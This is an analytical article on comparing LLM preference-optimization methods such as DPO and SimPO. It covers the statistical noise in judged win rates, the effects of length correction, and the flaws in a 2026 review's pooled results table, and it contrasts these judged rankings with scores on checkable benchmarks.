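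The Llama-3-Base column comes from the paper's appendix, which differs from the main table on RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO. The main table gives CPO a raw win rate of 8.1% and an LC win rate of 10.8%, figures that Cho and colleagues repeat but that the appendix gives for RRHF. The appendix is probably right. Its CPO answers average 2,495 characters, and the length correction should lower the score of a model that writes so much more than the baseline, whereas the main table's LC rate for CPO is higher than its raw rate. CPO's raw win rate is ahead of KTO's in the appendix but four points behind it in the main table.

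In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with preference labels from a better reward model, ArmoRM. DPO and SimPO then tied on raw win rate, at 47.5%. On Arena-Hard, IPO scored 36.6%, SimPO 36.5% and DPO 35.2%. SimPO kept a clear lead only on length-controlled win rate, with 53.7% against DPO's 48.2%. Meng and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters less when the starting model and preference data are good, and attribute SimPO's remaining advantage to its shorter answers.

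### Which gaps are larger than the noise

A win rate is an average over a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. With $\bar p$ for the win rate as a fraction, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{N}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{N}}$$

With AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is at most 1.5 points at a win rate of 25% and 1.8 points at 50%. It reaches this limit if every verdict is a plain win or loss. Because the judge gives probabilities, the errors Meng and colleagues report are a little smaller, at 1.3 points for most methods on Mistral-Instruct and 1.4 for SimPO. They call these figures standard deviations, but their size shows they are standard errors.

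The difference between two methods has a standard error of its own. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

The correlation $\rho$ measures how much the two models tend to do well on the same prompts. Models trained from the same SFT model probably have a fairly high correlation, which makes the estimate of their difference more precise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) generalizes this calculation by fitting a single statistical model to all the scores. Both approaches require the verdict on every prompt, so someone with only the published averages must guess $\rho$. The next table gives some raw gaps as multiples of their standard error, first for $\rho = 0$ and then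 for $\rho = 0.5$, a value chosen for illustration. A multiple of about two is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Setup | Pair | Gap (points) | Multiple, ρ = 0 | Multiple, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO over CPO | 6.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | CPO over DPO | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO over KTO | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | KTO over IPO | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
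| Mistral-Base | SimPO over R-DPO | 8.0 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-Base | SimPO over DPO | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | SimPO over DPO | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO has a clear lead over CPO in raw win rate, and CPO is clearly ahead of the rest. The next six methods, from DPO down to KTO, are within 1.3 points of each other and effectively tied. R-DPO's rise from seventh place to second after the length correction is therefore smaller than it sounds, because its raw win rate was only 0.4 points below third place.

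The evidence for CPO's fall is stronger. CPO led R-DPO by 4.3 points before the length correction and trailed it by 3.5 after. Both comparisons use the same verdicts on the same answers, so chance in the choice of prompts can't easily explain a swing of 7.8 points.

Meng and colleagues give no errors for LC win rates. If these are also about 1.3 points, SimPO's 4.8-point lead over R-DPO is real, R-DPO's lead over CPO is borderline unless the correlation is substantial, and R-DPO and DPO are indistinguishable. They do report 95% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard, which are 20.8 to 25.0 for CPO and 18.8 to 22.7 for SimPO. CPO's first place is therefore uncertain, but both methods are clearly ahead of DPO and R-DPO, whose intervals end at 18.0.

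With 36 pairs to compare, one or two would probably cross the usual threshold by chance even if all nine methods were equally good.

These errors cover only the choice of prompts, but retraining the same method with a different random seed also changes the result. Cho and colleagues trained SimPO three more times on Mistral-Instruct and obtained an LC win rate of 31.4%, plus or minus 1.4 points. Three runs estimate the spread only very roughly. If the 1.4 points is a standard deviation and other methods vary as much, then with a correlation of 0.5 the smallest reliable gap grows from about 2.5 points to about 4.6. SimPO's LC lead over R-DPO just exceeds that, but CPO's raw lead over DPO does not.

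Judges also add some randomness. *SGDPO* (2025) reports that GPT's verdicts on identical answers varied notably more from call to call on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench, while *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) found MT-Bench less reliable than AlpacaEval 2. The variances are hard to compare because the two benchmarks use different scales.

Results vary more between teams than between seeds. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, DPO reached an LC win rate of 20.5% on Mistral-Instruct, compared with 26.8% in the 2024 table. SimPO still led with 29.0%, compared with 32.1% in the table. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO beat SimPO on Llama-3-Base by 3.6 points on raw win rate and 2.5 on LC win rate. A reader could not have predicted from the error calculations above that the order of the two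 best-known methods might flip in another laboratory.

### Does the correction favour methods that restrain length?

R-DPO and SimPO both include a mechanism to counter length bias, and researchers often compare them using a metric that removes the effect of length. This looks circular, since the metric seems to favor methods that share its assumptions.

If the regression works as intended, there is no circularity, because a method gains nothing on LC win rate by writing concisely. The correction only removes the disadvantage that concise answers have on raw win rate. But when Hu and colleagues compared the corrected results with human votes, the largest errors all overrated short answers, so a method that keeps answers short might score higher than it should.

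SimPO benefits less clearly from the length correction than its design suggests. The table compares it with DPO. The last row comes from *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, in which Sun (2026) retrained both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Setup | SimPO's answers compared with DPO's | Raw lead (points) | LC lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 26% longer | 8.3 | 6.4 |
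| Mistral-Instruct | 21% longer | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 13% longer | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 3% shorter | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 11% shorter | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, Sun's runs | 8% shorter | −1.8 | 2.2 |

In the first three rows, SimPO's answers are longer than DPO's and the correction reduces its lead, so circularity can't explain those wins. In the last two rows, SimPO leads only after the correction, so whether it beats DPO there depends on whether its shorter answers are as good as the LC win rate implies.

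A method can produce long answers and still do well on the corrected metric. Of the four methods Sun compared on that model, his own, which adds a penalty to DPO, produced the longest answers and scored highest on both win rates.

*AdaDPO* (2026) gives a clearer warning. It compares a DPO variant with DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. The variant wins 13 comparisons on LC win rate but only nine on raw win rate, about what chance would give. Its answers are shorter in 12 of the 16, and its largest LC gains come where answers are shortest. Verbosity doesn't drive the improvement, as *AdaDPO* argues, but an LC win rate that overrates short answers would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing a real improvement from this bias takes evidence from outside the metric, such as tests with known answers or human votes (a Gemma model trained with SimPO did climb on Chatbot Arena).

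SimPO also leads on raw win rate in all four of Meng and colleagues' original setups, which is good evidence against the charge that its lead depends on the length correction. On Llama-3-Instruct, though, the raw lead is within the noise and disappears with the newer labels.

The SimPO paper also argues, less convincingly, that SimPO hardly exploits length because its length-controlled (LC) win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. On Mistral-Instruct, however, the LC rate is lower. A higher LC rate also mainly shows that a model writes less than the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. SimPO doubled the length of Mistral-Base's answers, from 914 characters to 1,868, and the LC rate was still higher than the raw one.

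The SimPO paper also reports that many DPO variants do no better than DPO, and this finding hardly depends on the length correction. Testing eight other methods against DPO in four setups gives 32 comparisons. The other methods beat DPO in six of these on raw win rate and in seven on length-controlled (LC) win rate, with SimPO accounting for four of the wins on each measure. On Arena-Hard they beat DPO in 12, half of them on Mistral-Instruct, where DPO finished seventh.

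## A 2026 review that recommends a method from compiled win rates

Many developers consult reviews to choose a method, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) recommends SimPO as the default. Raheja and Pochhi, two independent researchers, posted the first version of the preprint on 3 January 2026. They argue that the number of alternatives to RLHF has left practitioners without clear guidance. They classify methods by how each one models preferences, how it keeps the trained model near its starting point, and whether it learns from a fixed data set or from answers the model writes during training. Most of the preprint is theory, but it also contains a table of benchmark results and a guide to choosing a method.

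### The results table

In the table below, GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics with known answers, and cost is relative to supervised fine-tuning. WPO (weighted preference optimization) is a DPO variant that gives more weight to answers the current model is likely to write.

| Method | Starting model | Cost | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2, LC (%) | MT-Bench | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
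| SimPO | Llama-3-8B | 1.2× | 34.1 | 31.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 |
| PPO | Llama-3-8B | 4–8× | 31.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 | 74.3 |
| ORPO | Llama-3-8B | 1.0× | 28.5 | 26.3 | 7.6 | 73.1 |
| DPO | Llama-3-8B | 1.5× | 27.8 | 25.1 | 7.6 | 73.2 |
| IPO | Llama-3-8B | 1.5× | 26.9 | 24.8 | 7.5 | 73.0 |
| KTO | Llama-3-8B | 1.3× | 25.4 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 72.8 |
| SFT model | Llama-3-8B | 1× | 18.3 | 15.2 | 7.1 | 72.1 |
| WPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | 1.5× | 62.3 | 76.7 | 8.6 | – |
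| SimPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | 1.2× | 59.1 | 72.4 | 8.5 | – |

The six trained Llama models differ on the judged benchmarks, with scores from 23.6% to 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 25.4% to 34.1% on Arena-Hard. At face value, SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is well beyond sampling error.

On GSM8K, the same six models all score between 72.8% and 74.3%. The test has 1,319 problems, so SimPO leads DPO by about nine problems, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Almost all the measured evidence for choosing one of these methods over another therefore comes from LLM judges.

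The Llama models also rank in the same order on all three judged benchmarks, except that DPO and ORPO tie on MT-Bench. The rankings were less consistent across benchmarks in the 2024 SimPO comparison. On Llama-3-Base, for example, DPO beat IPO by 3.8 points in LC win rate but trailed it by 1.9 points on Arena-Hard.

Raheja and Pochhi don't report raw win rates or answer lengths. They describe "length hacking" as a training problem and attribute it to annotators and reward models that prefer longer answers. They don't consider whether the judges used for the results in their own table also prefer longer answers.

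### From the table to a recommendation

The guide rates five methods in eight situations. Here "strong" stands for a strong recommendation and "yes" for a suitable method:

| Situation | PPO | DPO | SimPO | IPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited compute | – | yes | strong | yes | strong |
| High-quality, diverse data | yes | strong | strong | yes | yes |
| Limited or biased data | strong | – | yes | yes | – |
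| Concern about verbosity | yes | – | strong | yes | yes |
| Need for stability | – | yes | strong | strong | yes |
| No reference model | – | – | strong | – | strong |
| Only good/bad labels | – | – | – | – | – |
| Single-stage training | – | – | – | – | strong |

Some of this advice, such as the advice on reference models and single-stage training, follows from how the methods work and doesn't depend on win rates. The compute figures for SimPO and DPO also agree with a measurement by Meng and colleagues, in which SimPO took about 20% less time than an ordinary implementation of DPO. But the row for good/bad labels is empty because the guide has no column for KTO, which the preprint itself describes as needing only such labels.

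The advice on verbosity and stability concerns how trained models behave, so it needs evidence. Raheja and Pochhi rate SimPO and IPO above DPO for developers worried about verbosity, but models trained with each method wrote longer answers than DPO models in three of the four original setups in the SimPO paper. Length normalization removes one incentive for long answers, but it doesn't guarantee short answers.

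The preprint's account of stability is inconsistent. In the introduction, Raheja and Pochhi attribute mode collapse, in which a model loses variety in its answers, to overly strong penalties for moving away from the reference model. In a later table, they attribute it to weak regularization and recommend a stronger penalty. They also credit SimPO's target margin with providing regularization that DPO lacks. The margin increases the gap that the loss requires between the two answers, but it doesn't restrain the model from moving away from its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that raising the margin lowered the average log probability of preferred answers, which helped at first but could eventually make the model degenerate.

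Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, report that SimPO was unstable. On a model with 135 million parameters, SimPO's win rate fell from an early peak of about 37% to between 5% and 20% within five epochs. This is weak evidence against SimPO as Meng and colleagues designed it. Meng and colleagues trained for one epoch and recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5, whereas Najafi and Fyshe tried values from 0.01 to 0.5. The SimPO formula in Najafi and Fyshe's paper also omits the division by answer length.

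Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO to most practitioners with moderate compute and reasonable data as "the best trade-off of simplicity, stability, and performance". To support the claim about performance, they cite the SimPO paper's finding that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO. They also cite a finding by Ivison and colleagues that better preference data brought an 8% improvement, compared with 2.5% for using PPO instead of DPO, and suggest that the field may be working on the wrong variable. If so, a developer with time for only one improvement should probably improve the data rather than change the loss.

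### Tracing the Llama-3-8B rows

The preprint describes no training runs. Raheja and Pochhi write that they synthesize findings from more than 50 papers, but they don't state which paper each score came from. The citation beside each method is to a paper about that method, usually the one that introduced it.

The cited papers can't be the source of the scores in most of the Llama rows. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, but the papers cited for PPO, DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO first appeared between 2022 and March 2024, so their original experiments could not have used it. Only the SimPO paper appeared after Llama 3's release.

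The SimPO paper is the obvious place to look, since it applies five of the six methods to Llama-3-8B. (Meng and colleagues left a comparison with PPO to future work.) It has two original Llama setups, Llama-3-Base and Llama-3-Instruct. The label "Llama-3-8B" in the review could refer to either. All figures are in per cent:

| Method | LC: review | LC: Llama-3-Base | LC: Llama-3-Instruct | GSM8K: review | GSM8K: Llama-3-Base | GSM8K: Llama-3-Instruct |
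|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 15.2 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 72.1 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 25.1 | 18.2 | 40.3 | 73.2 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| IPO | 24.8 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 73.0 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 23.6 | 14.2 | 33.1 | 72.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| ORPO | 26.3 | 12.2 | 28.5 | 73.1 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| SimPO | 31.5 | 22.0 | 44.7 | 73.9 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

None of the review's scores match those in the same row for either setup, or those from the later version of the Instruct experiment, which used ArmoRM labels. The Arena-Hard scores also differ in all three cases. The review's AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores for SimPO on Gemma-2-9B-it, 72.4% and 59.1%, do match the SimPO paper exactly.

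The review also ranks the methods differently, with ORPO second, 1.2 points ahead of DPO. In the SimPO paper, the LC ranking of these five methods in both original Llama setups is SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO. ORPO trails DPO on LC win rate in all four of the paper's original setups, by 0.4 and 2.3 points on the Mistral models and by 6.0 and 11.8 on the Llama models, though it beats DPO on Arena-Hard in one of them, Mistral-Instruct. A developer who followed the review could therefore choose ORPO over DPO expecting better answers as well as fewer resources to train, even though DPO did better in the largest published comparison of the two on Llama-3-8B.

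The mismatch on mathematics may have more serious consequences, because a developer who relied on the review's table would have no reason to check for a loss in accuracy. In the review, every method raises the GSM8K score slightly. In the SimPO paper, DPO and SimPO each lower it by 18 or 19 points on Llama-3-Instruct, and ORPO is the only one of these five methods that raises it on Llama-3-Base. The size of the loss depends on training choices. In a separate test, Meng and colleagues trained SimPO at their highest learning rate and accuracy fell from 78.5% to 57.4%, while at the lowest rate it was 77.9%.

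### Why correctly copied win rates can't be pooled

A table of win rates compiled from different papers can mislead even if every figure is copied correctly. A win rate depends not only on the method but also on the starting model, the training data, the decoding settings (which control how randomly a model chooses its words), the baseline model and the judge. Authors often change several of these and still report the result as an AlpacaEval 2 score.

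Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, used GPT-4o as the judge and an earlier version of GPT-4o as the baseline. Najafi and Fyshe averaged the verdicts of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and used the SFT model as the baseline. The table sets their LC win rates beside one setup from the SimPO paper:

| Source | Starting model | Judge | Baseline model | Before training | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
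|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, tuned on UltraChat | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 17.3 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 38.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.1 | 36.8 | 36.5 | 40.8 |
| Najafi and Fyshe | same as the first row | GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | the starting model | 50 | 64.5 (best run) | – | – |

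Suppose a reviewer compares KTO with DPO on an 8B Llama model by taking one score from each of the first two rows. KTO leads by 11 points if its score comes from Yang and colleagues and DPO's comes from Meng and colleagues, but trails by 11 if the sources are swapped. The reviewer has copied every number correctly in both cases, yet the gap within each paper is only four points, with KTO ahead in one and DPO ahead in the other.

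Najafi and Fyshe started from the same SFT checkpoint as Meng and colleagues, but their best DPO win rate is 64.5%, compared with 18.2% for Meng and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, since Najafi and Fyshe compared their models with the SFT checkpoint and Meng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much stronger. Before preference training, the checkpoint scores 50% against itself but only 6.2% against GPT-4 Turbo. Najafi and Fyshe warn that their win rates aren't comparable across model sizes, because each size has its own baseline.

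A rough conversion is possible with the Bradley-Terry model, in which odds multiply. The odds of a win at 18.2% are 0.222, and at 6.2% they are 0.066. DPO's odds against the SFT model should then be

$$\frac{0.182/0.818}{0.062/0.938} \approx 3.4,$$

which is a win rate of about 77%, not 64.5%. The remaining gap could come from the judges or from training. Najafi and Fyshe added a second preference data set and, to save memory, trained only small add-on matrices in part of the network.

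The length correction also depends on the baseline. In the SimPO paper, the DPO model on Llama-3-Base wrote 1,585 characters per answer on average, fewer than GPT-4 Turbo's 2,049 but more than the SFT model's 1,082. With GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the correction raised the DPO model's win rate from 15.5% to 18.2%. If the baseline were the SFT model, the DPO model's answers would be longer than the baseline's, and the correction would normally lower its win rate. LC win rates against different baselines can therefore reflect quality at quite different answer lengths.

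In the review's table, SimPO scores 31.5% when the starting model is Llama and 72.4% when it is Gemma. That 41-point gap is more than five times the range of scores among the six trained Llama models. Meng and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B-it already had a length-controlled win rate of 51.1% before they trained it.

**Training data.** In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two sets of answers to UltraFeedback prompts, both labelled by the ranking model PairRM. Training on the model's own answers gave an LC win rate of 34.0%, compared with 27.7% for answers from various other models. For Zephyr, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, its own answers gave 13.7% and the other models' answers gave 20.8%. Because the effect reverses between models, a reviewer can't correct for the source of the data by adding a fixed number of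 points.

Meng and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.9 for the Llama models, 0.7 for Mistral-Base and 0.5 for Mistral-Instruct. They chose the Llama setting by testing DPO at five temperatures, then used it for every method. This is reasonable within one study, but another team may choose a different temperature. Without further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 26.0% in their paper and 24.6% in Sun and colleagues' paper. The 1.4-point difference is small, but it is larger than the gap between ORPO and DPO in the review.

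### A change of judge

Dubois and colleagues ran a small test that isolates the judge. They scored five models on AlpacaEval with three different judges and kept GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. Each row gives one judge's LC win rates for the five models, in per cent:

| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
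| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0 | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, even though each judge is also one of the models being ranked. The scores vary widely between judges, by 17 points for Mistral Large, so comparing scores from different judges can reverse the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 28.9% with Mistral Large as judge, slightly more than Mistral Large's 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as judge, yet every judge places Mistral Large at least 11 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

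The stable order is encouraging for anyone who compiles rankings, but the five commercial models differ greatly in strength. Neighbouring models in the table above are at least 2.0 points apart, while in the review DPO leads IPO by 0.3 points and IPO leads KTO by 1.2. The table therefore gives little reason to expect rankings this close to stay the same under a different judge.

### Can a common comparison method solve the problem?

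Medical researchers face a similar problem when no trial compares two drugs directly. If separate trials have tested each drug against the same third treatment, researchers can compare the two drugs' improvements over that treatment. A review of preference optimization could use DPO as the shared comparison, since nearly every paper on the subject includes it.

Write $w$ for a win rate as a fraction, and suppose its log odds are the sum of a method's strength $a$ and a constant $s$ for the paper's setup. For method A in paper 1 and method B in paper 2, direct subtraction gives

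$$\log\frac{w_{A,1}}{1-w_{A,1}} - \log\frac{w_{B,2}}{1-w_{B,2}} = (a_A - a_B) + (s_1 - s_2).$$

The last term is the error from pooling. Subtracting each paper's own DPO result before pooling removes it, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ cancel within their papers. But this works only if a change of setup helps or hurts every method equally.

Even when methods are compared with DPO, the results differ between papers. KTO's odds of winning are 1.22 times DPO's in the Llama experiment of Yang and colleagues, but only about 0.73 times DPO's in both original Llama setups of the SimPO paper. SimPO's odds are 1.2 and 1.3 times DPO's in the SimPO paper, and 1.8 times DPO's in the experiment of Yang and colleagues. Comparing methods with DPO removes some of the error, but the result still depends on which papers the reviewer chooses.

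### The case for compiling results

Few developers can afford to train a model with every method before choosing one. If a review didn't compare results across papers, they would have to do so informally. An imperfect summary is useful if it helps them rule out weak options or find the two or three methods worth trying.

Some rankings also stay the same across setups. In LC win rate, SimPO beats DPO in all four original setups of the SimPO paper and on both models that Yang and colleagues tested with a different judge and baseline. The second result is especially useful because Yang and colleagues were promoting a different method and had no evident reason to favour SimPO over DPO. Najafi and Fyshe write that DPO consistently beat SimPO in their experiments, but their unusual SimPO settings make this hard to interpret. On their smallest model, SimPO's early peak of 37% was also well above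 DPO's best score of 16.3%. SimPO is therefore a plausible method to try first, though these papers support it better than the review's table does.

SimPO's lead over PPO in that table is more doubtful. Yang and colleagues found PPO ahead of SimPO in LC win rate on both models, by 40.5% to 38.2% on Llama and 44.3% to 40.8% on Qwen. PPO learns from answers that the model generates during training, so the two methods also differ in their training data. The review estimates that PPO costs four to eight times as much as supervised fine-tuning, so many developers would still choose SimPO because it costs less.

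### What a usable table would contain

A review could keep its summary and let readers check it by printing the following for each score:

- The paper, version and table that supplied it, or a statement that the reviewers ran the experiment themselves.
- The exact starting checkpoint, the preference data and the source of the labels. "Llama-3-8B" alone covers models whose LC win rates before training were 6.2% and 26.0%.
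- The dated version of the judge, the baseline model and the decoding settings. Yang and colleagues call their judge "GPT-4o-latest", a name that doesn't identify a fixed version.
- The raw win rate, the LC win rate and the average answer length.
- The standard error and the number of training runs.
- The scores of the SFT model and of DPO in the same experiment.

The review should also group results from each experiment in a block, so that readers compare methods under the same conditions. The reviewer can then count how often one method beats another across blocks. SimPO beats DPO on LC win rate in all six setups of Meng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, and KTO does so in only one. The count doesn't show the size of each gap, so it should accompany the scores, not replace them. The reviewer must also count each experiment only once, because later papers often reprint the 2024 SimPO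 scores as their own baselines.

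## A 2025 survey that scores the methods without a judge

Reviewers can avoid differences between judges and baseline models by testing every method on questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues did this in their March 2025 survey. They followed the training setups of the SimPO comparison, with the same nine methods and four starting models, and used six checkable benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face:

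- IFEval has about 500 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- BBH has 23 difficult tasks that take several steps of reasoning.
- MATH has 5,000 competition problems in mathematics.
- GPQA has about 450 hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- MUSR has about 760 problems that require reasoning about the facts of a story.
- MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

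Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* gives the leaderboard's settings. For instance, the prompt includes three worked examples before each BBH question and none before a GPQA question. On BBH, GPQA, MUSR and MMLU-Pro, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so neither length bias nor better writing can affect these scores.

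The table gives the average over the six benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 25.4 | 34.9 | 31.9 | 38.6 |
| RRHF | 25.2 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 38.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.0 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| CPO | 26.4 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.0 | 34.8 | 37.3 |
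| ORPO | 31.6 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 37.3 |
| R-DPO | 26.0 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 38.5 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 37.8 |

SimPO had the highest LC win rate in all four setups, but here it ties for sixth on Mistral-Base and comes fifth on Mistral-Instruct, third on Llama-3-Base and sixth on Llama-3-Instruct. On Mistral-Instruct, no method matches the SFT model's average, although all nine raised its LC win rate. On Llama-3-Instruct, only RRHF beats the SFT model, by 0.1 points.

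Liu and colleagues write that ORPO "consistently achieves the highest average scores" on the two base models. That is true of Mistral-Base, but on Llama-3-Base SLiC-HF leads with 35.1%, and ORPO is fourth with 34.5%. They also write that ORPO outperforms the other methods on IFEval, BBH and MATH, but on Llama-3-Base SLiC-HF scores highest on IFEval and BBH, and KTO scores highest on MATH. The table provides weaker evidence for choosing ORPO for a base model than the text implies, and someone who relied on the text might not notice that ORPO comes last on Mistral-Instruct and ties for last on Llama-3-Instruct.

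### How small the gaps are

Most of these differences are about as large as the sampling error. If $s_k$ is the standard error on benchmark $k$, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_6^2}$$

At typical Llama-3-Base scores, the standard error is about 2.2 points each for IFEval and GPQA, 1.8 for MUSR, and about 0.5 each for MATH and MMLU-Pro. The average score then has a standard error of about 0.6 points, even if BBH contributes no error. If two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between their averages must be at least about 1.2 points to be reliable.

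All nine methods score within 1.6 points of each other on Mistral-Instruct and within 1.4 on Llama-3-Instruct, so most of the order in those columns could be due to chance. On Llama-3-Base, seven of the nine are within 1.2 points. ORPO's 3.0-point lead over KTO on Mistral-Base is the clearest lead in the table, but 2.6 points of it come from IFEval, where ORPO scores 28.4% and KTO 12.9%.

IFEval also accounts for most of the movement between the SFT models and the trained ones. The next table gives the change from the SFT model, averaged over the nine methods, in points:

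| Benchmark | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +9.0 | −5.0 | +7.9 | −3.1 |
| BBH | +2.2 | −0.5 | +2.1 | +0.6 |
| MATH | −0.4 | −0.1 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | −0.9 | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| MUSR | +0.3 | −0.8 | −1.7 | +0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The base models had learned only from a public set of dialogues, so preference training could still teach them a good deal about following instructions. The Instruct models had already been through their developers' training, and on average they got worse at following instructions after preference training.

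### Comparing the two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ methods, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Methods with equal scores share the average of their ranks, which makes the formula slightly approximate. These are the ranks for Mistral-Base, with the LC win rates of Meng and colleagues:

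| Method | LC rank | Checkable rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1 | 6.5 | −5.5 | 30.25 |
| R-DPO | 2 | 8 | −6 | 36 |
| DPO | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| ORPO | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| KTO | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| IPO | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| RRHF | 7 | 9 | −2 | 4 |
| SLiC-HF | 8 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| CPO | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The squares add up to 121.5, so

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \times 121.5}{9 \times 80} \approx -0.01$$

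Knowing a method's place in one ranking therefore tells a reader nothing about its place in the other. The same calculation for the other setups, for raw win rates, and for two of the benchmarks separately gives the following correlations:

| Setup | LC and average | Raw and average | LC and IFEval | LC and MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | −0.01 | −0.27 | 0.52 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.38 | −0.43 | 0.65 | −0.53 |
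| Llama-3-Base | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.75 |

With nine methods, a correlation must reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none in the first column comes close. The Llama-3-Base row uses the LC win rates from the SimPO paper's appendix. Using the rates from the paper's main table, which are probably wrong for three methods, would raise the row's first correlation to 0.31.

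These low correlations don't prove that the two kinds of test disagree. If the ranking of methods on the checkable tests is mostly noise for the Instruct models, it would correlate weakly with any other ranking, even a perfect ranking of quality.

The length correction matters most on Mistral-Instruct, where the correlation is −0.43 with raw win rates and 0.38 with LC win rates. The correction lowers CPO, which is eighth on the checkable average, and raises R-DPO, which ties for first. This mildly supports the correction, but on Llama-3-Instruct it slightly lowers the correlation.

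Of the sixteen correlations, only the negative one between LC win rate and MATH on Llama-3-Instruct passes the threshold. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in sixteen, so this one needs support from other data.

### The same tests with different prompts

A checkable score still depends on how the tester presents the questions. Chat models learn from text in which special markers separate the user's turn from the model's, and they may perform worse if a test leaves the markers out. Hugging Face used the markers when it scored the models that Meng and colleagues had released. Liu and colleagues don't mention the markers when describing their experiment.

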